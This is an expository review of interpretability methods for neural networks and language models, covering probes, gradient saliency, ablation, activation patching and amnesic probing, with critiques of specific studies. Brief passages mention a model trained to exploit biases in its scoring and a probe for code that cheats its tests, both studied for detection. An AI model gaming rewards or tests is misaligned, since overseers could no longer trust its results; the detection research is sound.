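Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a similar risk in the language model Qwen3-14B. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different collection, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising the collection's subject matter or layout.

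To test this, they fitted a linear formula that uses the collection, the number of answer options and the length of the response to predict the activations. They subtracted its predictions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because each collection corresponds to exactly one reasoning type. Subtracting everything the collection predicts therefore leaves the three groups with almost the same average activation. A linear probe trained with the usual loss then does best by ignoring the activations, just as it does with a XOR b. This would happen even if the model had a direction devoted to deduction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work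 a version that subtracts only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

Their other results don't settle the question either. The probe was still nearly perfect when they used only the two collections with four answer options, so it was using more than the number of options. They report that the number of options alone predicts the reasoning type 33.3% of the time, but a classifier could use it to get two thirds right by identifying every two-option question and guessing between the other two types.

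They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the intended description was the closest in 42.5% of cases. They then pushed the activations from one group's average towards another's on at most 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = 6/21, or 0.286. With so few questions, one answer changes the result by about 7 points, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

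The experiment therefore shows that the 100% result is not evidence of separate reasoning types, though such types may still exist. A version with a planted answer would use questions with the same layout and subject matter for all three types, much as Sahoo and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks.

### Gradients that highlight where a digit could have been

To test saliency methods, researchers can plant the answer in a known part of the image. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made each image by stacking two blocks. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. Their networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blacking out the block of lines changed almost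 none of the predictions.

The gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues built a second dataset with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the decisive feature appears in other images.

A simpler version of the task shows how this happens. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are 0. The function

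f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5

classifies every input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five, whichever number carries the signal. If the signal is in x3, four fifths of the total gradient falls on numbers that contain nothing.

Shah and colleagues prove that this can happen in an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and little noise in the data. One of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is equally large everywhere the signal can occur and zero everywhere else. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern on the ten-number task.

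Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the map is supposed to show. The gradient of f is correct, since raising x1 from 0 would raise the output. Likewise, in the two-block images, the gradient may show that drawing part of a digit over the lines would change the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object that people usually read a map as showing which parts of this image led to this prediction, and would wrongly conclude that the lines mattered.

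Gradient × input removes the problem from the ten-number task because the empty positions are multiplied by zero. It may not help with the two-block images, where the lines are part of the input too. Training networks on images altered to fool them did help, and their gradients then highlighted only the digit.

### Shortcuts that the network has to take

A planted feature is useful only if the network depends on it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built images and models in which they knew which features should matter more, and found that some attribution methods are more prone to false alarms than others. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly matched the label, and argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature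 Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested that argument and found that a network trained on those images could classify them from the animal alone as well as from the background alone, so highlighting the animal was not necessarily a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by making the original content of the images useless for predicting the labels. They took photographs of two bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin flip. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur around the edges, to every image with a positive label. A network that did not use the artefact would average only 50% accuracy, and its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

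They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, they measured the share of each map's total score, ignoring signs, that fell within the region where the artefact could appear. They used the whole region because a network can also rely on the artefact's absence. By their standard, a perfect map would score close to 100%.

None of the five methods did so consistently. The best, a gradient-based version of SHAP, placed 69% of the score in the region on average. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so an evenly spread score would have placed 40% there. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the image.

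The 31% that SHAP placed outside the region may not all be error. Suppose the output is 10·w plus forty small terms, where w is +1 or −1 and each small term is +0.5 or −0.5 at random. The sign of the output matches w more than 99.8% of the time, so classifying by sign would be almost perfectly accurate. But the absolute contributions are 10 for w and 20 for the small terms together, so a correct attribution would give w only a third of the total. Even when high accuracy guarantees that the artefact decides the class, other inputs can still affect the score.

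Other results are harder to explain this way. A network has to rely more on the artefact as its accuracy rises during training, so the share of the attribution score in the artefact's region should rise too. Only SHAP with watermarks showed this consistently. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Its absence was the reason for a negative answer, so a person looking at the map for such an answer could easily miss the reason.

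Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the artefacts were. SHAP, which did best overall, detected larger watermarks better than smaller ones, so it was least reliable for the watermarks that people are most likely to overlook. No other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend.

In practice, a network can often use both a shortcut and the real content. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is perfect. If the artefact is added first, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. If the birds are added first, they give at most 80% accuracy, so the artefact adds at least 20 points. The Shapley method averages these two gains, so the artefact should get at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. As r rose, the share of credit SHAP gave watermarks clearly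 fell, as expected. This didn't happen with the other artefacts, even though SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values.

Zhou and colleagues found similar problems with attention weights, which show how much each word's vector contributes to a text classifier's summary of the text. They changed every article in a set of beer reviews to "the" if the review's label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, but articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This shows that attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter. The network may still have attended to useful vectors, because a BiLSTM had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each one. The vector for "beer", for example, could indicate whether "a" or "the" came before it.

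### How far the results carry over

The two methods produce false alarms for different reasons. A probe can find any information that happens to remain in the activations, such as the letter *c*. The gradient's false alarms come from changes that would affect the output but are not present in the input. It was zero for the five numbers that never carry the signal. Saliency maps also missed causes, such as the absence of a watermark. The probing experiments focused on false alarms, so they provide little evidence about how often probes miss a property that the network needs.

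Watermarks and single letters are much simpler than the features networks learn on their own, which may be spread over many pixels or activations and correlated with one another. This simplicity matters more when a method passes a test than when it fails. One clear counterexample, however simple, refutes the claim that high probe accuracy means the network uses the probed feature. But a method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtle texture, and figures such as 90.3% and 69% are not estimates of how well methods perform on natural features.

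Some evidence suggests that gradients also have problems with natural images. Shah and colleagues trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, with the rest blacked out, and another on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. If large gradients mark the useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. On two sets of ordinary photographs, it was less accurate whenever they kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels. This is weaker evidence than a test with a planted answer, because a new network may learn from pixels that the original one ignored.

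It is harder to make a property useless to a language model, because knowing about tense, number and almost everything else in language helps it predict the next word. Researchers would have to filter the whole training text. They can instead add a behaviour afterwards, as they did with the model trained to exploit biases in its scoring. The Jacobian lens had no misses or false alarms on that model, but one planted goal is not enough to estimate how often the lens would find others.

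Another option is to build a language model whose last steps are known. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model developed at Guide Labs. They labelled its training text with over 33,000 concepts and inserted a layer that represents each concept as a direction. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and from unlabelled parts of the activation. They also masked some words during training, so the baseline for measuring an input word's contribution can be a mask, which the model has already been trained on.

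The exact sum shows how much each direction contributes to the output, but not whether the direction represents the concept it is labelled with. A direction labelled "medicine" might instead respond to a formal style common in medical text. The sum also doesn't show how the earlier layers compute the concepts. The last step would be too easy a test of gradient methods, because gradient × activation is automatically correct for a weighted sum. Attributing a concept's activation to components in earlier layers would be a harder test, but the design doesn't provide a known answer there.

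## Tests that change the component

Most networks have no known correct explanation to check an interpretation against, but a researcher can still change a component and see whether the output changes. This directly tests whether the network uses the component. The conclusion a researcher can draw depends on what replaces the component.

### Ablation, removal of a direction and swapping

Ablation sets a component to a constant, usually zero or its average activation. This removes everything the component carries, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show which property mattered. Ablation to zero can even do damage when the component carries no information. Suppose a unit h always outputs 5, and the next layer computes

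max(0, h + x − 5)

For any positive x, the result is x. Setting h to 0 makes the result 0 for every positive x up to 5, even though h doesn't depend on the input. Setting h to its average, 5, changes nothing because h is always 5.

Setting a unit to its average output can do more damage than setting it to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The average may be a value the unit never outputs. For example, a unit that outputs 10 for a tenth of all images and 0 for the rest has an average of 1.

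Removing a direction is aimed at one property. If h is a layer's activation vector and d is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h·d)·d

The dot product h·d measures how much of the direction d the vector h contains, and the formula h − (h·d)d subtracts that amount. For h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of d. But a max(0, z) unit can never output −0.6, so the next layer receives a value it never received in training. The network's output may then change because of that unfamiliar value rather than because the property is missing.

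Swapping, or activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it has when the network runs on another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use swaps in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, because each component then takes only values that it has on some input. The combination of values can still be one that no input would produce. For example, if two units always agree in the data, swapping only one of them can make them disagree.

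A swap can also test whether a model gives a specific predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues suppose that language models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If certain directions hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The researchers looked for these directions with distributed alignment search, which learns directions that make the swaps succeed. At the best layer, the swaps gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma 2 2B. General damage would rarely produce exactly 32, so the successes are good evidence that the directions affect the carry. Because many swaps failed, the directions, or the idea of a carry, describe these models only partly.

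### Ablating class-selective neurons

If a network depends on its class-selective neurons, ablating them should do more harm than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues tested this by zeroing one unit at a time (a whole channel in convolutional networks) and comparing the rise in loss with the unit's class selectivity index. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and ablating many highly selective units had almost no effect. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more.

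Depth explains part of that negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth and ablations in early layers do more damage. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found a negative relationship mainly in the early layers and none in the later ones. They suggest that highly selective units may harm a network, but the correlations don't establish this, since a unit can matter less than its neighbours and still help.

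The drop in overall accuracy is also a poor test of whether a network uses a class-selective unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that ablating one unit barely changes average accuracy, but finds that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. Ablating a unit selective for beds, for example, had this effect on bed-related classes. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 50 percentage points on one class lowers the average by only 0.05 points. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, the class that loses accuracy isn't always the one the unit is selective for, and gains on other classes can cancel the loss.

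The best-known selective neuron in a language model has a similarly uncertain role. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, in a network that Meta AI (2020) describes as trained to predict individual letters. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later ablated this "sentiment neuron", and *Selectivity considered harmful* calls the effects on performance equivocal. The same paper cites Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. A neuron's selectivity is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

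### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective in *Selectivity considered harmful*:

loss = classification loss − α · average class selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting. With α = −1, the average selectivity of an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, while stronger penalties lowered accuracy.

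Penalizing selectivity did not improve the accuracy of a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while changing accuracy by about 2%. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

The penalty might only shift selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted mixture with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, although it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers. At least in the earlier layers, then, the penalty removed some selectivity rather than only shifting it to mixtures.

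These experiments are strong evidence that image classifiers can do without most of their class selectivity. They provide little evidence about whether an ordinary network uses its selective neurons, because the penalty produces a different network. A network with "cat neurons" may rely on them even if another network can recognise cats just as well without them. Meta AI therefore goes too far, in its account of the work, when it argues that researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on such neurons if networks without them perform just as well.

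### Neurons chosen by probes

A probe's weights can also be used to pick out neurons. A 2022 workshop study, *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared those neurons with the ones whose ablation did the most damage in four image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG16. The two sets were only weakly related. When the researchers ablated groups of units, selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This makes sense because even a highly selective unit may be nearly always at zero, in which case setting it to zero changes few outputs.

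Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested a more ambitious claim, that a handful of neurons detect and control a language model's tendency to make up answers. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. A sparse probe choosing among 348,160 neurons needed only nine to distinguish the two groups fairly well on a set of trivia questions, scoring 0.81 where guessing gives 0.5.

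The interventions gave a much weaker result:

| Model and questions | Unaltered accuracy | Selected neurons set to zero | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedicine | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect that random neurons don't reproduce. But their significance test compares the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control. On the trivia questions, the random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. In MedGemma, they changed accuracy by twice as much as the selected neurons did, in the other direction. Accuracy also fell when the researchers silenced the "hallucination neurons", whereas removing a source of false answers should raise it. (The probe may have included some neurons that signal correct answers.)

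The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When the researchers resampled the trivia data and retrained the probe, the average overlap between selections was 0.47, roughly that of two sets of ten neurons that share six or seven. Cavus and colleagues accept that the neurons are predictive but not a unique location for the behaviour.

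### When other components do the same job

If several neurons carry the same information, removing one of them may change nothing. This happens in the small network from *Dead Salmons*, where units A and B both copy the input X and either is enough to make the output 1. These are the results for X = 1:

| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 |
| Both set to 0 | 0 |

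If two units are redundant, removing either one alone may leave the network's output unchanged, even though the two together determine it. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would then conclude that the network used neither. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. Leavitt and Morcos think such redundancy may explain why studies of selective neurons disagree. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who confirmed that selective units seem unimportant when removed one at a time, but found signs from removing units cumulatively that selectivity helps.

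Training with dropout can encourage redundancy, because storing several copies of the same information protects a network from the loss of random units. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network would store only as many copies as this protection required. They trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, some on true labels and some on random ones. All of them tolerated the loss of about as many units as dropout had removed in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. The result fits the prediction, though the researchers didn't identify the copies.

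Ablating components in groups can expose redundancy, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Ablating larger groups also does more general damage, so a researcher needs to know how much damage ablating a random group of the same size would do.

### Amnesic probing

Another way around redundancy is to remove one property from a whole layer, wherever the layer holds it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

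1. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations.
2. They removed from every activation vector the directions that the classifier relied on.
3. They trained a new classifier on what remained and removed its directions too, and repeated this until a classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. They ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

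As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The next table gives their results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. BERT could see the words it had to predict, and with no directions removed it got about 94% of them right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
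|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The clearest evidence of use is for part of speech with 12 tags. Removing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for the control, which removed random directions. For grammatical relations, the control did nearly as much damage as the real removal, which is unsurprising when only 30 dimensions remain. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal. By their own rule, there is no evidence of use when the control does as much damage, yet they list grammatical relations among the properties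 that matter for word prediction.

A linear probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word started a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words, so the step that turns the last layer into words apparently didn't need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

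Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than the phrase boundaries, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the test would have missed all but the strongest relationship. The properties also rank in exactly the same order by effect size as by number of directions removed, from grammatical relations down to the end of a phrase. Properties with more labels lose more directions in each round, so the raw effects can't rank the properties by importance, as they acknowledge.

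The control matches the number of directions removed but not how widely the activations vary along them, which also affects how much damage the removal does. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this with a second control, in which they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed much more than that property.

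In the experiment with hidden words, removing part of speech reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Removing random directions had little effect on determiners and lowered accuracy on conjunctions by about five points. After part of speech was removed, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". This is further evidence that BERT had lost information about part of speech, since general damage would be much less likely to produce this pattern.

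Removal also didn't always do the most harm at the layer where a probe did best. When the words were hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only in the last layers. When the words were visible, probes exceeded 80% accuracy in every layer, but removal did by far the most harm at layer 11.

### Whether removal is complete and precise

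Amnesic probing removes only what a linear classifier can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered most of the information, presumably from nonlinear traces. So when a removal has no effect, the network may still have enough of the information to use. A large effect is also hard to interpret, because the removal may have destroyed other properties as well.

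Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The correct verb agrees in number with the subject, "boy", not with "keys". They changed BERT's information about the subject and checked the result with new probes trained on separate data.

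Completeness, in their sense, is how close the fresh probe's answer comes to the intended one. After a perfect removal, the probe should give singular and plural a probability of ½ each. After a perfect change from singular to plural, it should be certain of plural. The second score measures how little the probe's answer about the other noun changes. (Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it is neither class selectivity nor probe selectivity.) Both scores run from 0 to 1. These are results for the last layer, with each method at its best setting:

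| Method | What it does | Completeness | Other noun spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the property, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes the property with as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation to the opposite value, using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Changes the activation along the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

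A completeness of 0.33 means that after the removal, the fresh probe still gave one of the two answers a probability of about 83% on average. Much of the information may therefore have survived. But every English noun has a number, so no real sentence produces an activation without that information. Canby and colleagues point out that the fresh probe was not trained on such activations and may respond to them unpredictably. A low score could therefore result from incomplete removal or from the probe's unreliability on these activations.

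No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient-based changes such as FGSM gave the best combination of the two scores in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in the last three. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

AlterRep also reduced BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. Canby and colleagues see the link between more reliable interventions and larger effects as support for their scores. But at the last layer, the subject's grammatical number nearly always matches that of the verb BERT is about to choose. Reversing one may also reverse the other, so the result shows that this information controls BERT's choice of verb, but not that BERT worked it out from the subject.

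### How well gradients predict a swap

Swapping every neuron activation one at a time in the language model Chinchilla 70B would take 2.7 billion swaps for a text of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these swaps with two forward runs and one backward run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend using it as a filter and then checking the highest-scoring components with real swaps. Correcting false alarms then takes little compute, but a component that the filter misses may never be tested.

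Researchers compared estimates of each swap's effect with the results of real swaps in Pythia language models of up to 12 billion parameters. The estimates found the important components with less computation than any rival method they tried, including swapping random groups of components, even when the two inputs were unrelated pieces of text. However, some important components received scores that were far too low.

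Gradients can underestimate the effect of a swap when attention is saturated. An attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores for the earlier tokens into weights. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first scores 6 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A swap that makes its score 1 lower than the second's reduces the weight to 0.269. The slope at 6 is so small that the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.017, about a fortieth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues solved this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

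The other reason the gradient can miss a component is that its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates found several neurons in Pythia-12B that the ordinary method had missed. However, one of the three largest misses had no direct effect on the output, so this kind of cancellation can't explain it.

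Mueller and colleagues tested whether such estimates identify the right set of connections. They ranked the connections between a model's components, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced what passed through the rest with values from another input. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. Their score is the average gap between this amount and full recovery over sets of many sizes, so 0 is perfect. They also trained a model to use a known set of connections and measured how often a method ranked a connection in that set above one outside it.

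| Ranking method | Known connections (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Real swaps, one at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, slopes averaged over five steps | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

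In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Both forms of attribution patching did far better than chance. Averaging the slopes gave the best results overall, but not on the hard science questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in these methods with a different backward rule and reports that this also works well for connections between large parts of Llama 3.1.

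Real swaps did worse than random on the known connections and poorly on Qwen, even though they are what gradients are meant to approximate. Mueller and colleagues mention that they had to use fewer examples for real swaps, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. In the network with A and B, each single swap has no effect when X is 1, so even a perfect estimate of single swaps would rank both units last. The benchmark therefore measures how useful a ranking is rather than how accurately it predicts the effect of each swap.

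The ranking also depends on which inputs the researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a component's importance as an average over all relevant inputs, which researchers estimate from a sample. It notes that they seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose two components have true average effects of 0.30 and 0.25, and each effect varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects vary independently, a sample of 100 inputs ranks them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 1%. A list of the "top" components can therefore change from one sample to the next even if every swap is exact. Researchers can see which components stay on the list by repeating the selection on fresh samples, as Cavus and colleagues did for their probe.

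## Studies that apply gradients and probes to the same network

Probes and gradients can each rank a network's components. If the two rankings agreed, the components where a property is easiest to read would also be the ones the network uses. Some studies compare the rankings, and others combine probes and gradients into a single measurement.

### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two rankings in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, for example about cities or inventors, and told it to answer each one incorrectly with "True" or "False". Their probe is a single direction w in layer 20, found with a method from Bürger and colleagues (2024). In 98% of pairs, the true statement scored higher on w than the false one.

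To divide the layer into components, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features:

h ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

Here h is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on the current input. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

probe ranking: the size of w·dᵢ

gradient ranking: the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ

M is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance, so they are related but differ in most of their top features.

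They then removed 16 features at a time by subtracting fᵢ·dᵢ for each, and counted how often the model's answer changed. They also measured how much the probe's score changed relative to its original value.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
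| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the direction of a probe's weights doesn't identify the features the model uses. The result supports that narrow claim, but it doesn't fairly compare probes with gradients, because neither ranking accounts for how strongly a feature fires. If feature A has an alignment of 0.9 with the probe and fires at 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the probe's score. If feature B has an alignment of 0.3 and fires at 5, it adds 1.5, yet the probe ranking places it below A.

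The set in the top row corrects this. The researchers found it by looking for a small set of features whose contributions, fᵢ·(w·dᵢ), add up to the probe's score. Only 3 of these 16 features were also in the top 16 of the probe ranking. Removing this set moved the probe's score more than twice as far as removing the ranking's top 16, and changed the model's answers almost three times as often. The features that contribute most to the probe's score therefore affect the model's answers here, and Tiwari and colleagues accept that their criticism applies only to rankings that ignore activation.

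They didn't make the same correction for the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the activation would have been the natural correction, since the experiment measures the effect of removing features. Without that test, the 5.4% shows only that ranking features by gradient alone works poorly.

Firing strength doesn't fully explain how many answers a removal changes. Removing the features ranked highest by the probe took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, yet it changed half as many answers. The paper suggests that removing the shared features changes more answers because they are both active and aligned with the probe. But a feature can rank high on both lists without being active, and the gradient ranking was almost unrelated to average activation (correlation 0.07).

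The random control is also easy to beat. Most features are inactive on any one input, so removing 16 random ones usually changes almost nothing. Random features that fire about as strongly as the selected ones would make a better comparison.

It is also unclear whether the shared features represent truth. In a run with 800 statements, removing them changed 12% of the model's "True" answers to "False" (86 of 710) but only 4% of its "False" answers to "True" (4 of 90). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues see the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features carry the probe's truth signal, but features that merely favour the word "True" would have the same effect. Asking the model to answer "A" or "B", with the meanings of the letters varied at random, could separate these explanations.

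Removing the whole probe direction from the layer changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model's output depends on that direction. Here too, a random direction with the same spread would be a useful control. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features still did better than features high only in the probe ranking, but by a smaller margin (12.2% against 8.5%).

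All these results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. An attempt to repeat the analysis in Qwen3-8B, on a probe for code that cheats its tests, failed at an early step. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score, so the SAE's features couldn't account for most of what the probe detects.

### Three methods on one inference task

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) compared probes, integrated gradients and activation swaps on a version of BERT they had trained to judge how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm generated the correct labels by working out how each pair of matching phrases is related and combining the results. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT computes the same intermediate relations, such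 as the one between the two sentences' objects.

Linear probes could extract the relation between the objects from nearly every location the researchers tried, and subtracting the probes' accuracy on a control task made no important difference. For the swaps, the researchers replaced the activation at one location with the activation from a run on another sentence pair. A swap succeeded if BERT then gave the answer that the algorithm gives when it takes the relation between the objects from the other pair. Swaps worked at only a few locations, the best being in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

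So at most locations, a successful probe was not evidence that the activation there controls the answer. But Geiger and colleagues swapped activations one location at a time, which can miss a location's effect when other locations hold copies of the same information.

The paper tests integrated gradients on sentence pairs that differ at exactly one position. As expected, activations at that position received higher scores than activations at a randomly chosen position, which the paper describes as consistent with the swaps. However, it reports scores only for the first layer, because in later layers the attribution concentrates on the marker whose vector BERT uses for its final answer. The test shows that integrated gradients can find the word that decides the answer, but not whether they would find the location in the fourth layer.

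Geiger and colleagues also object that a single score gives too little information about what a component does. In their example, a network adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit computes 3 + 4, another computes 5 + 2, and the output is their sum. Integrated gradients give each unit a score of 7, although the units combine different inputs. This limitation comes from using one number per unit. Conductance, which also uses gradients, splits each unit's score by input, giving 3 and 4 for the first unit and 5 and 2 for the second.

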